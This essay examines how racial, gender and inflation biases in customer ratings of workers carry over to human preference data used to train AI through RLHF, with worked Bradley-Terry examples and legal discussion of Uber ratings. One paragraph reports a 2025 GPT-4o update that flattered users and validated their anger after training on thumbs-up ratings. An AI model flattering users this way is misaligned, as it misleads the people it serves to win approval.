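# What biased customer ratings imply for AI trained on human preferences

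## How does a rating become a training signal, and what can go wrong with it?

Ride-hailing apps, freelance marketplaces and sites for finding a plumber ask customers to rate the people who serve them, mostly on a scale of one to five stars. AI developers collect similar judgments by having people read a language model's replies and record which ones they like better. The developers then use those records to change how the model writes. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

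Research on customer ratings suggests that some customers score a worker lower because of the worker's race or gender, and that average scores rise over time without the work getting better. The judgements that train AI may have the same faults, but RLHF uses judgements differently from a system that averages stars. Some errors that distort a star average therefore cancel out arithmetically in RLHF, while others remain.

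On a platform, a rating applies directly to the worker who received it. When a passenger gives a driver four stars, the app averages that score with the driver's other scores. Depending on the platform, the average can affect a worker's pay, their position in search results, or whether they keep their account.

### The steps of RLHF

The path in AI training is longer. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, the developer trains a model that only continues text on example questions and answers until it can hold a conversation. Second, the developer collects human preferences and trains a reward model on them. Third, the developer uses the reward model's scores to adjust the language model.

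Suppose a user asks for a short toast for a colleague's retirement, and the model writes two. Reply A has better jokes, and reply B is a bit flat. A rater reads both and picks one. The developer stores the prompt, both replies and the choice, and repeats this for many other prompts. Here, "rater" means anyone whose judgement becomes a score or a choice, whether a customer, a paid annotator, a user or an AI judge.

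The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer, so that it outputs a single number for any reply instead of more text. Nobody tells it what number a good toast deserves. It has to find numbers that predict the raters' choices, and the link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

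Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two replies. If they are equal, the formula gives 50%. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, it predicts that a rater will pick A 73% of the time. Training then penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Over a large dataset, training adjusts the scores until they fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

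Adding ten to both scores leaves the prediction at 73% because, as Lambert notes, only the gap between scores matters. This is important for the question of bias.

The formula is much older than AI training. The psychologist Louis Thurstone developed a similar one in the 1920s to measure things like the seriousness of crimes. *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, a meta-analysis of studies that score items by having people compare them, finds that Bradley-Terry is the most common model in those studies too. Its examples of such items include students' writing and cold-brew coffee.

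In the third step, the language model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible replies to a prompt. The policy writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely. No human needs to read these replies. If raters tended to prefer toasts with jokes, the policy will write more jokes, including for people the raters never met.

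In practice, some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the stored comparisons. For mathematics and code, developers often reward answers that pass an automatic check, which needs no rater. Commercial developers also combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply among the things the company tries to reward, and says that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. Rater judgements are therefore one part of the training signal, though a large part wherever quality is a matter of taste.

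### Comparisons and single scores

The rater of the two toasts made a pairwise comparison. The alternative is a pointwise rating, a score for one item on its own, such as stars or a thumbs up. Platforms more or less have to use pointwise ratings, since a passenger takes one car at a time. According to Lambert, AI developers commonly train on comparisons and keep pointwise scores as extra information. This is the usual way for people to tell a machine what they want, but Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, regard it as very limited, since people could also demonstrate, correct or explain.

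Pointwise scores and comparisons can look alike on screen. Many annotation tools offer a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", which resembles a star rating but is still a comparison. Developers often discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner. They can also create comparisons from pointwise scores by pairing the top-scored reply to a prompt with a lower-scored one. This changes little if the same rater scored both replies, but if different raters did, the winner may have scored higher only because its rater was more lenient.

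### Who the raters are

Contracted annotators judge the replies in most of the big preference datasets. They follow written instructions and often work through a specialist data company. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset, three to five annotators independently judged each pair of replies and justified each choice in a sentence or two. Their instructions included penalising replies in the wrong language and checking whether code had enough comments. The developer then needs a rule for combining the judgements on each pair into one label, a step called aggregation.

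Users are the second source. ChatGPT occasionally shows two replies side by side and asks which is better, and most chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users know more than any annotator about what they were asking for, but have no particular reason to answer carefully. They model this with one number per user, an attentiveness $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

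$$P(\text{user picks } A) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

where $p$ is the share of the whole population that would prefer A. If 70% of people prefer A, a fully attentive user picks A with probability 70%, a half-attentive one with probability 60%, and someone clicking at random with probability 50%. To estimate $\eta$, Cai and Li generate the two replies with two different models, one stronger than the other, and look at how often each user sides with the stronger.

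User ratings can also be consistently biased. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and withdrew it within days. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that such ratings can favour agreeable replies, and that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

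The third kind of rater is another AI model, which reads the two replies and picks one. AI raters are attractive because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he treats human data as noisy but not very biased, and AI data as biased but not very noisy.

A third-party rater belongs neither to the rated party nor to the organisation that acts on the rating. Passengers and chatbot users are both third-party raters. Contracted annotators fit the description only loosely, because the developer pays them and writes the rules they follow, and an AI judge run by the developer doesn't fit it.

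Unlike passengers, who always rate their own ride, annotators usually rate replies to somebody else's question. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers chat with AI systems and rate the conversations afterwards, then had three outsiders rate 96 of the 314 conversations as if they had been the user. A user excited about moving out west gave one of these conversations 1 out of 5, while the outsiders gave it an average of 3.67. More generally, users liked conversations in which they felt that the system talked like them, but the outsiders' ratings of that similarity had little to do with the users' own. The outsiders didn't agree much with each other either. Their agreement was below 0.25 on every question, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a small study of casual chat, and an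 outsider can probably judge an answer to a tax question much better than a stranger's rapport with a chatbot.

Leaving the judging to users creates two problems. One is that users may reward flattery, and Lambert reports that the field has not settled whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the replies. The other is that if raters judge only their own conversations, a low score could mean a bad reply or a harsh rater, and there is no second rating of the same reply to show which. The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) therefore combines prompts that raters wrote themselves, which cover real use better, with prompts that the researchers set in advance, which show how different people judge the same thing. Platforms mostly have to rely on prompts that users wrote themselves.

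### What a rating is made of

It helps to write a rating as a sum:

**rating = quality + rater's leniency + group-linked shift + random noise**

Leniency is a rater's general tendency to score high, so a severe rater has negative leniency. The group-linked shift is the amount a rater adds or subtracts because of the group they associate with the person or text. Noise is the part of a rating that would change if the same rater did the job again.

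British exam boards faced a version of this problem long before AI developers did. They needed to know whether a grade from one board was worth the same as a grade from another, but the examiners who could judge this differed in severity. *Paired Comparison Methods* (Bramley, 2007) explains the standard solution, which is to have each judge compare two exam scripts. It models a judge's impression of a script as the script's quality, adjusted for the judge's severity, plus random error. The outcome of a comparison depends on the difference between the judge's two impressions, so the severity cancels out because it is the same in both.

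The same subtraction works with the group-linked shift included. For one rater and two items A and B:

$$\text{rating}_A - \text{rating}_B = (\text{quality}_A - \text{quality}_B) + (\text{shift}_A - \text{shift}_B) + (\text{noise}_A - \text{noise}_B)$$

Comparing one rater's scores for two items removes the rater's leniency. It also removes any bias that shifts both scores equally, but a bias triggered by a trait that only one item has remains.

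Return to the two toasts. Say that A has a true quality of 3.5 and B of 3.2, and that A is in Scots dialect while B is in standard English. Two raters each mark dialect down by 0.5. One is lenient and adds 1 to everything; the other is severe and subtracts 1. Ignoring noise, they give these four ratings:

| | Reply A (dialect) | Reply B (standard) | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 4.0 | 4.2 | −0.2 |
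| Severe rater | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 |

In each column, the two raters' scores differ by two points. If the lenient rater had scored only A and the severe rater only B, A would have won by 1.8 points. With the raters swapped, A would have lost by 2.2. Within each row, both raters put B ahead by 0.2, but A is actually better by 0.3. Comparing each rater's scores for A and B therefore removes the two-point difference between raters but leaves the half-point error they share.

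If the noise follows the curve in the Bradley-Terry formula, with the numbers above in its units, raters would pick A 57% of the time on quality alone, but they pick it 45% of the time with the shift. A reward model that fits the choices made with the shift will score B 0.2 above A. That gap combines 0.3 points of quality in A's favor with 0.5 points of prejudice against A, and the model can't separate the two because it learns only from their sum.

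The cancellation argument, which people sometimes state too broadly, applies to differences in judges' leniency but not to prejudices they share. In Whitehouse and Pollitt's *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (2012), 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays and produced a ranking with a reliability of 0.97, where 1 would be perfect. Whitehouse and Pollitt write that comparison cancels "the bias of individual judges", by which they mean leniency and severity, and they are right about those. But a prejudice that all 23 judges shared would also have produced a very reliable ranking. (They had removed anything from the essays that could identify the candidate, which deals with part of this problem separately.) Similarly, in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judging paintings agreed with each other more when they compared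 than when they scored. One would expect that once leniency drops out, so the agreement is weak evidence about whether the experts shared tastes or prejudices.

Bramley notes that comparison won't remove a judge's bias towards scripts from their own exam board, though an analyst may be able to detect it by checking whether that judge's surprising choices cluster on those scripts. Most of the exam studies avoided the problem by never giving judges scripts from their own board. He adds that the judges must broadly agree on what makes a script good. Subtraction removes differences in how high people score, but not differences in the qualities they are scoring.

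Ratings contain a lot of noise. Even after careful training, a single person's scale can vary from one day to the next, according to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017). Comparing two items in one sitting avoids that problem, but comparisons are inconsistent too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs of replies again after three days and favoured the same reply in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Noise of this kind makes training data less efficient, but it doesn't push the policy in any particular direction, because it is equally likely to favour either reply.

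### Three faults that are easy to confuse

Target bias is a change in scores caused by the group associated with the rated person or text, when quality is equal. For example, a customer might give a Black electrician four stars for work that would have earned a white electrician five. The half-point penalty for Scots is another example.

A rater-group difference depends on who is judging. Older raters, for example, may prefer the toast with fewer jokes. If one group scores everything lower, the difference belongs in the leniency term and comparison removes it. If the groups want different things from a toast, the difference remains, and it isn't clear that anyone should remove it, since neither group is making a mistake. Statistical clean-up can discard these real differences in taste. In Cai and Li's model, a user who often sides against the stronger AI model looks inattentive. Some of those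 users will be clicking at random, but others may have read both replies carefully and have unusual taste, and a filter on attentiveness would drop them too.

Rating inflation is a rise in average ratings that better quality does not explain. In the sum above, it means everyone's leniency increases over time. This is a problem for a platform, which has to compare one driver's scores from this year with another's from three years ago. Inflation should not affect a pairwise comparison, because the leniency is subtracted out as before, but it can affect thumbs-up data, which involves no such subtraction.

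Flattery doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings, because agreeing with the user is not a group trait. But mathematically, it works just like target bias. If only one of two replies agrees with the rater, the bonus for agreement doesn't cancel out when the replies are compared.

### A worker has a race, a reply has cues

Ratings of drivers and ratings of chatbot replies differ most in what the rater can be prejudiced about. A driver has the same race and gender on every ride, so a passenger who marks drivers down for either will do so every time, which lowers those drivers' averages. A chatbot's reply has no race or gender and at most contains cues, such as a dialect, the names of the people in a story, or a political stance.

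So in RLHF the shift occurs only when the two replies in a pair differ in the cue, and often they won't. In the textbook procedure the same model writes both replies. If both toasts are in Scots, the penalty applies to both and A wins 57% of the time, as it should. The user's own dialect is part of the prompt, which both replies share, so a rater who thinks less of the user has no obvious way to penalize one reply more than the other. Pairs from two different models, as in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, may differ in such cues more often. All this is inferred from the subtraction, and how often real pairs differ in such cues would have to be measured.

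When they do differ, the damage spreads further than it can on a platform, where an unfair rating lowers one driver's average. A reward model takes what it learned from a pair of toasts and applies it to cover letters and wedding speeches that no rater saw. The third step of RLHF then pushes the policy towards whatever scores higher, which can turn a slight preference among raters into one the policy follows almost every time.

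## How strong is the evidence that customers rate workers by race and gender?

Black drivers could average fewer stars than white drivers even if passengers weren't prejudiced, because the two groups might drive at different hours or have been on the app for different lengths of time. To find target bias, a researcher has to compare work of equal quality, and the studies differ mainly in how well they do this. Experiments can keep quality equal by design, but their raters are often students or people imagining a taxi ride. Studies of real ratings have to rely mostly on statistics to account for differences in quality.

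Taken together, the studies are fairly strong evidence that some customers rate workers lower because of their race. The evidence on gender is more mixed, since women score lower than men in some settings and higher in at least one. The gaps in real workplaces are mostly small.

### Experiments in which the work is identical

*Discrimination by Algorithm*, by the law professor Keith Cunningham-Parmeter (2023), describes an experiment by MacNell, Driscoll and Hunt in an online class. Students could reach their instructor only by email and online comments, which made the instructor's gender easy to disguise. The researchers led half the students to believe they had a man and half to believe they had a woman, regardless of the instructor's actual gender. Students who thought they had a man gave significantly higher scores for fairness, enthusiasm, professionalism, respectfulness and promptness.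 The difference in promptness scores is striking because anyone can check promptness against the date on an email.

The experiment compared only four groups of students, two for each gender the instructor was said to be, so one unusually harsh group could have shifted the result. Also, unlike most customers, students may be rating someone who grades them.

Hekman, Aquino and colleagues (2010), in *An Examination of Whether and How Racial and Gender Biases Influence Customer Satisfaction*, tested race as well as gender. They filmed actors playing a university bookstore employee serving a customer. The actors differed in race and gender but followed the same script. Students who believed the employee was real rated the service from one to seven, and they gave women significantly lower scores than white men. Across their laboratory and field samples, Hekman and colleagues found that customers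 were less satisfied with women and non-white employees even when performance was comparable. They attribute this to customers rating anonymously, without training, and usually without a standard to judge against.

A third experiment, by Greenwood and colleagues, more closely resembles how customers rate workers on platforms. Cunningham-Parmeter reports that participants read about an imaginary ride with a named driver and then rated it. When the car was dirty or the driving erratic, they rated women significantly lower than men for the same ride. On a platform, that kind of bias would do the most harm to women whose ratings are already near the cutoff.

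These designs separate bias from real differences in quality about as well as any study can. They are less informative about the size of the bias among paying customers, because someone rating a stranger in a video has little else to go on, while a diner has also judged the food.

### A restaurant chain

Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou (2023) studied diners' ratings at 25 restaurants of a US casual-dining chain in the Pacific Northwest. Diners paid on a tablet at the table and were then asked, on a scale of 0 to 10, how likely they were to recommend the restaurant. Managers used the answers to evaluate servers. Between January and September 2016, the restaurants collected 259,281 responses, from about 18% of the diners asked. One of the three researchers summarises the study in Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality*.

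On average, minority servers scored 0.6% lower than white servers, and women 0.8% lower than men. White women and minority servers of either gender scored between 1.0% and 1.3% lower than white men. At the median server's average of 8.75, that gap is about a tenth of a point. Women were also two percentage points less likely to receive a perfect 10.

The restaurants assigned diners to servers in rotation, so no group of servers got more than its share of difficult customers. The rotation also spread complaints about the food and music evenly, which matters because the survey question doesn't mention the server. Rotation doesn't account for differences in how well servers did their jobs, so the researchers used statistical controls, including each server's experience, speed, sales and workload.

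Controls can miss things like warmth or an accent, so the researchers added two tests. One compared members of the restaurant's loyalty programme with other diners. If minority servers were worse in some unrecorded way, both groups should notice. If diners instead rely on stereotypes when they don't know a server, regulars should do so less. Brookings reports that the racial gap is closely linked to diners' uncertainty about servers, which supports the stereotype explanation. Another possible explanation is that regulars care less about some trait, such as an accent, that bothers newcomers.

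Brookings attributes the gender gap to the higher status of men in restaurant work rather than to missing information. If regulars and newcomers lowered women's ratings by the same amount, the loyalty test can't be used to distinguish status-based prejudice from an unrecorded difference in service.

The other test adjusted for each server's past ratings, on the reasoning that in a fair system those ratings already reflect how good the server is, so race and gender should add nothing. This reasoning has two weaknesses. Past averages are partly luck, so they would only partly adjust for a real difference in service, and some of that difference would still appear as a gap between groups. And if past ratings were themselves biased, adjusting for them would hide some of the prejudice the test is meant to detect.

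The researchers also had to guess race and gender from servers' names, using software backed up by image searches. Wrong guesses put some servers in the wrong group, which probably makes the measured gaps slightly too small. The evidence for racial bias here is good, and the evidence for gender bias is decent but depends more on the controls.

### TaskRabbit and Fiverr

Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (2017) relied only on statistical controls in *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*. In late 2015 they collected 3,707 worker profiles from TaskRabbit, where people hire help for moving and housework, and 9,788 from Fiverr, where they buy online services such as translation. Two paid labellers looked at each profile photo and recorded the race and gender they saw. This method is sensible because customers also infer race and gender from appearance.

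The researchers then compared workers with similar records on the site, such as length of membership and, on TaskRabbit, completed tasks. Their model estimates how much a worker's perceived group changes the odds of having a higher rating. Converted from the model's coefficients, the results are:

| Perceived group | TaskRabbit | Fiverr |
|---|---|---|
| Black, compared with white | 26% lower odds | 36% lower odds |
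| Asian, compared with white | no clear difference | 20% lower odds |
| Women, compared with men | no clear difference | 19% higher odds |

Odds make the gaps look large. On TaskRabbit, where customers give a thumbs up or down, the average worker perceived as white had 98% positive ratings and the average worker perceived as Black had 97%. On Fiverr the median ratings were 4.8 and 4.6 stars. (The paper's closing summary says that Asian workers on Fiverr were rated higher than others, but its own model has them lower.)

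The evidence of prejudice against women is mixed. White women on TaskRabbit received 10% fewer reviews than comparable white men, which may mean that customers hired them less, but their ratings weren't clearly worse. On Fiverr, women did better, especially in male-dominated categories such as databases.

Neither the databases result nor the restaurant result follows from the common theory that customers mark people down for doing a job they associate with the other gender. Most restaurant servers are women, so customers are unlikely to think of serving as a man's job. Hannák and colleagues suggest that women may have to be exceptionally good to succeed in a male field. If so, the women on Fiverr were better than the men they were compared with, and the model wasn't comparing workers of equal quality.

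The same doubt applies to race. The model includes how long a worker has been on the site and how quickly they answer messages, but not how good the translation was. Hannák and colleagues describe their findings as correlations and say they can't determine the causes from their data.

Some of the controls may also hide bias. TaskRabbit awards "Elite" status to busy workers with at least 98% positive reviews, and the model compares Elite workers with each other. If prejudiced ratings keep some Black workers out of that group, the comparison removes part of the effect it is meant to measure.

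Fiverr's scale runs from 1 to 5, yet workers without a profile picture have a median rating of zero, presumably because the data count workers with no ratings as zeros. If so, the Fiverr results partly measure who gets hired and reviewed, and I would put less weight on them than on TaskRabbit's.

The written reviews on Fiverr suggest the same bias as the star ratings. Negative words about Black workers were more often adjectives, as in "a terrible designer", which describes the person more than the job. The researchers found no such pattern on TaskRabbit. They suggest that people may write more harshly about someone they have never met.

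The 2025 *Nature* study by Botelho and co-authors better separates bias from differences in work quality. Non-white workers on a home-repair platform earned 91 cents for each dollar white workers earned, and the platform changed its rating scale. Ravanera reports in *Changing the five star rating scale can eliminate effects of racism* that such a change can remove the racial gap, an effect that poor workmanship wouldn't explain.

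### Why a gap of one per cent matters

Many firms use rating cutoffs, so a 1% gap in ratings can matter more than it would if pay rose smoothly with ratings. In that case, a worker would lose only about 1% of the pay that depends on ratings. DoorDash warns couriers that it may remove them if their rating falls below 4.2 stars, according to Cunningham-Parmeter, and the cleaning platform Handy uses ratings to sort workers into pay tiers.

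Suppose the restaurant chain gave weekend shifts to servers with an average rating of at least 8.75, the median. If ratings were fair, 50 out of 100 women whose service quality was distributed like the whole staff's would get those shifts. If bias lowered each woman's average by a tenth of a point, she would have to give service worth 8.85 to score 8.75. By Brookings' figures, 8.85 is at the 60th percentile, so a penalty of about 1% would reduce the number of women getting weekend shifts by a fifth, from 50 to 40.

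The effect is this large because most servers' average ratings are clustered near the top of the scale, so an extra tenth of a point is enough to move a server past many colleagues.

Uber's cutoff was around 4.6 stars when Rosenblat, Barocas and colleagues (2016) described it in *Discriminating Tastes*, and Uber typically averaged a driver's last 500 rated trips. A driver with an average of 4.65 has 25 stars to spare over those trips. If seven passengers give one star instead of five, the driver loses 28 stars and falls below the cutoff. A driver with an average of 4.9 has 150 stars to spare and would stay above the cutoff after the same seven ratings. So a small amount of prejudice can cause a few drivers to lose their work while most keep theirs.

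Some drivers also received warnings based on only their last 25 trips. Over so few trips, a single passenger who gives one star instead of five lowers the average by 0.16.

### The Uber argument

US law doesn't let employers choose staff by race to satisfy customers' preferences. Harvard law professor Benjamin Sachs gives the example of a restaurant that hires only white male waiters, which is illegal even if most of its diners prefer them.

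Rosenblat and colleagues argue that ratings offer a way around this rule. Uber asks passengers to rate drivers and removes drivers whose average is too low. If passengers consider a driver's race when they choose how many stars to give, removals will partly follow race even if nobody at the company considers it. The company would then be acting on a preference that it couldn't legally act on if passengers stated it openly.

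Rosenblat and colleagues think bias in Uber's ratings is highly likely because researchers have found it in similar places, but they did not measure a gap themselves. Buyers on Craigslist, for example, made fewer and lower offers for an iPod when the photo showed it in a Black person's hand. Sachs relies on evidence from tipping. In one study of New Haven taxis, white drivers received average tips of 20.3% and Black drivers 12.6%. These findings make biased ratings plausible, but a tip costs money and a five-star rating doesn't, so any gap in ratings may be a different size. Rosenblat and colleagues call it "an open empirical question" whether Uber's passengers rate minority drivers lower, and outsiders are badly placed to answer it.

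They also expected drivers to have trouble in court. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects employees, but Uber classed its drivers as independent contractors. Even if drivers counted as employees, Uber could argue that it needs customer ratings to manage so many people. A driver would also need data that only Uber could assemble to show that the system harms a protected group.

The lack of data was a problem for Thomas Liu, an Asian former driver who sued Uber in 2020. In the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*, the trial judge accepted that Liu had plausibly alleged that discrimination could affect ratings. But Liu also had to allege a significant racial disparity in who lost their work. A survey of 20,000 drivers wasn't enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Again Wins Race Bias Class Action Dismissal in California* (2022), and a further attempt also failed.

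The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, supported Liu on appeal, arguing that a complaint only has to make a disparity plausible and that Liu's did (EEOC, 2023). The appeals court disagreed in June 2024, as Eslinger (2024) reports in *9th Circ. Won't Revive Ex-Uber Driver's Bias Suit*. A month later, the EEOC (2024) supported a rehearing and argued that the courts had applied too high a standard. These rulings concerned what Liu had to allege at the outset, so they are not evidence that Uber's ratings are fair.

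### When is the firm responsible?

Liu's appeal relied on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral-looking practice can be illegal because of its effects. Cunningham-Parmeter also doubts that this theory will have much success against customer ratings, because courts let employers defend a practice as a business necessity. He proposes treating biased ratings as deliberate discrimination instead, based on the customer's intent. His proposal covers only employees and leaves open whether gig workers are employees.

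The firm's liability would then depend on how much power it gives the customer. If software automatically fires anyone below a cutoff, Cunningham-Parmeter calls the customer an "action manager". The firm has in effect handed over its power to fire, so it should be liable for a prejudiced customer as it would be for a prejudiced supervisor, even if it didn't know about the prejudice. If a manager merely takes ratings into account, the customer is an "advisory client", and the firm should be liable only when a biased rating helped motivate its decision.

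Cunningham-Parmeter argues that even if firms don't control how customers rate, they control everything else. They design the rating system, collect the scores and decide what happens to a worker with a low one. They can also see each customer's history, so they could find a customer who has rated dozens of drivers and keeps giving women one star.

Workers can't tell which reviews are biased if they don't know who wrote them, and employers usually hide this information, as Sullivan (2022) notes in *When Customers Become Bosses*, a mostly admiring review of the article.

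The proposal works best against blatant bigots, but the bias in the restaurant study may not come from them. A gap of a tenth of a point could arise if one diner in ten gave a 9 instead of a 10, and no single diner's history would look suspicious. An audit of all the ratings could find the gap, but it wouldn't identify anyone who had discriminated on purpose, which leads back to disparate impact. Brookings recommends that approach, which would treat customer scores like any other employment test and make firms show that the scores are job-related.

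### A developer that buys judgements

The direct legal consequences for an AI developer are limited because Title VII protects people at work, not chatbot replies. The law could matter if a developer used ratings to decide which annotators to keep, or if an employer used the trained model to screen applicants, because those would be decisions about people.

The argument about responsibility carries over better, though only by analogy. A developer has more control over paid annotators than Uber has over passengers, because it selects them, writes their instructions and decides how to combine their answers. The developer would therefore find it harder to blame someone else for prejudice in the data. In RLHF, the reward model's scores change the policy without anyone reviewing each judgement, which is more like firing workers automatically than having a manager read customer comments.

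The developer is also the only party that can easily check the comparisons for bias. Drivers know their own average rating, but users whose dialect the model avoids have never seen the comparisons it was trained on. To check, the developer would need to keep each rater's individual choices and record which cues differed between the two replies.

Checking that raters are honest and careful wouldn't be enough to remove bias. Rosenblat and colleagues point out that a star rating is meant to record customer satisfaction, so a prejudiced customer who gives three stars may be reporting their satisfaction accurately. The same goes for an annotator who reads both toasts carefully and prefers the one in standard English. The label correctly records the annotator's preference, but the developer still has to decide whether to train on it.

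## Why do customer ratings rise over time, and what information is lost?

In early 2007, employers on a large online labour market gave the freelancers they hired an average of 3.74 stars out of five. By May 2016 the average was 4.85, and the share of jobs with a perfect score had risen from 33% to 85%. These figures come from Filippas, Horton and Golden's 2020 manuscript of *Reputation Inflation*. The freelancers may have become much better in those nine years, or employers may have started giving five stars for work that used to get four, which would be rating inflation.

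*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) reports rising average ratings in a labour market and four other marketplaces: a rival labour market, a home-sharing site, a site where people rent out a durable asset, and a service app that assigns a nearby provider. The rises in those four look much smaller, a few tenths of a star at most. But the five marketplaces sell very different things, and none of them lets people retaliate against a bad rating with one of their own. In the first labour market, for example, neither side sees the other's rating until both have rated or two weeks have passed.

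### Better work or lower standards?

Nobody has a record of how good each job was, so Filippas and colleagues used written reviews as a second measure of employers' satisfaction. Most employers who left stars also wrote a short review. The researchers trained a model to predict the stars from the words, using only reviews from the start of the period, and then ran it on all later reviews. Its predictions estimate how many stars a 2016 review would have come with in 2007.

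In this comparison the actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86, while the average guess reached only 4.25. The share of the rise that the reviews don't explain is therefore

$$\frac{4.86-4.25}{4.86-3.96} = \frac{0.61}{0.90} \approx 68\%$$

When the researchers trained the model on a larger set of reviews from later years, the share was 57%. In their 2017 working paper, Filippas, Horton and Golden had estimated it at 35 to 45% or more, and the abstract of the published version gives no figure, only "much of the observed increase". The evidence supports only a rough estimate of about half, perhaps more.

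Filippas and colleagues regard their estimates as conservative, because written praise may have inflated too. But their method could also overestimate inflation. A short review is an imperfect guide to how happy its author is, so the model's predictions stay close to the average in its training data. If employers really became happier, the predictions would rise by less than employers' happiness did, and the difference would be mistaken for inflation.

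Some other evidence doesn't depend on a model. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015, and it is hard to see how better freelancers would cause that. Ratings also rose among first-time employers and new freelancers, and for both cheap and expensive jobs, so employers learning whom to rehire doesn't fully explain the rise.

### What employers admitted in private

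For a while the platform also asked employers whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised not to show the answer to freelancers or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not". In the same period, fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Of the employers who would definitely not rehire, 28% publicly gave four stars or more. Employers almost never praised a freelancer in private while giving a bad public rating.

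In June 2014 the platform replaced this question with a private score from 0 to 10. The average private score then fell while the average public score rose slightly, even though the same employers were rating the same jobs. This is probably better evidence of inflation than the text model, but it covers only the first nine months.

### How five stars becomes the normal mark

Suppose a freelancer hands in sloppy work two days late. The employer thinks it deserves three stars, but that rating will lose the freelancer future jobs. The employer feels bad about that or expects an angry email, and has little to gain from being honest, so gives five stars. Once enough employers do this, five stars stops meaning excellent and means only that nothing went badly wrong. The next employer, who got decent work and would once have given four stars, now gives five because four looks like a complaint.

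Filippas and colleagues turn part of this story into a model with only good and bad ratings. After a bad job, an employer gives the good rating anyway if

$$b \le c\,\Delta w$$

Here $b$ is what the employer gains from telling the truth, $\Delta w$ is the pay a worker loses by getting a bad rating instead of a good one, and $c$ is the fraction of that loss that the employer feels, through guilt or trouble from the worker. All employers start out honest. In each round, some of those who have just received bad work find that the guilt or trouble outweighs the gain from honesty, and they stop rating honestly. Ratings rise quickly at first, then level off as fewer honest employers remain. The labour market followed the same pattern, gaining about half a star in 2007 alone.

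In the basic model, however, rating inflation reduces the pressure that causes it, so the model doesn't produce the last step of the story. Suppose half the workers are good and succeed 80% of the time, and the other half succeed 20% of the time. If all employers are honest, a worker with a good rating has a 68% chance of doing the next job well, and a worker with a bad rating has a 32% chance. If almost everyone lies about failures, the chance for a worker with a good rating drops to about 50%, while the chance for a worker with a bad rating stays at 32%. This roughly halves the gap, and with it the harm an employer does by honestly reporting a failure.

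Filippas and colleagues make bad ratings more damaging over time by adding disastrous jobs to their model. Only poor workers produce these, and every employer reports them honestly. With the same numbers, if all employers are honest, one in five workers with a bad rating is a good worker who had an off day. Once employers stop reporting ordinary failures, only disasters get bad ratings, and none of those workers is good. This addition seems realistic, but the gap between good and bad ratings needn't grow, because good ratings lose value at the same time.

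### Is it guilt or fear?

In March 2015 the platform began showing each freelancer's average private score on their profile. It updated the average only after five new scores, so freelancers couldn't tell who had given which. Fear of retaliation alone would therefore not have kept employers from scoring candidly. But the private scores started rising immediately, while the scores predicted from written reviews did not. On average, the gap between the two grew by 0.13 points on the ten-point scale.

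Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers don't want to hurt the person they are rating. They concede that freelancers may also have started asking for high private scores once those scores counted. The effect is also small. The result is good evidence that guilt can start ratings inflation, but not that guilt explains a rise of more than a full star.

Ratings can also inflate when raters have no worker to feel sorry for. In *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, Janssen and Ribar (2025) studied more than five million English-language reviews from the wine app Vivino. The average rating rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while the scores predicted from the review text stayed flat. Ratings from users with more followers, who might want to protect a reputation for accuracy, inflated about as much as everyone else's.

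Wine ratings rose less than a fifth as much as ratings on the labour market, which fits the idea that personal contact makes inflation worse. Some of the rise in wine ratings may come from the sample. Janssen and Ribar collected at most the 100 latest reviews of each wine, so their older reviews come disproportionately from wines that few people review, which tend to score lower than popular ones.

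Relationships between reviewers may also inflate ratings. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, an exploratory study of reviewers in a platform community, suggests that newcomers inflate ratings little at first, then more as they start returning favours to other reviewers. Veterans seem to become candid again because they want to help the whole community. If this is right, a platform's average rating depends partly on how long its reviewers have been on it.

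### What a five-star rating can still tell a customer

Rating inflation loses information because the scale stops at five stars. When a good freelancer who used to get four stars starts getting five, their rating matches that of an excellent freelancer who already had five, and no later correction can separate them. Without this limit, inflation would do little harm, because ratings could rise and still show who was better, just as prices can rise and still show which of two goods costs more.

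Entropy gives a rough measure of the loss. It is the average amount of information in one rating, counted in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

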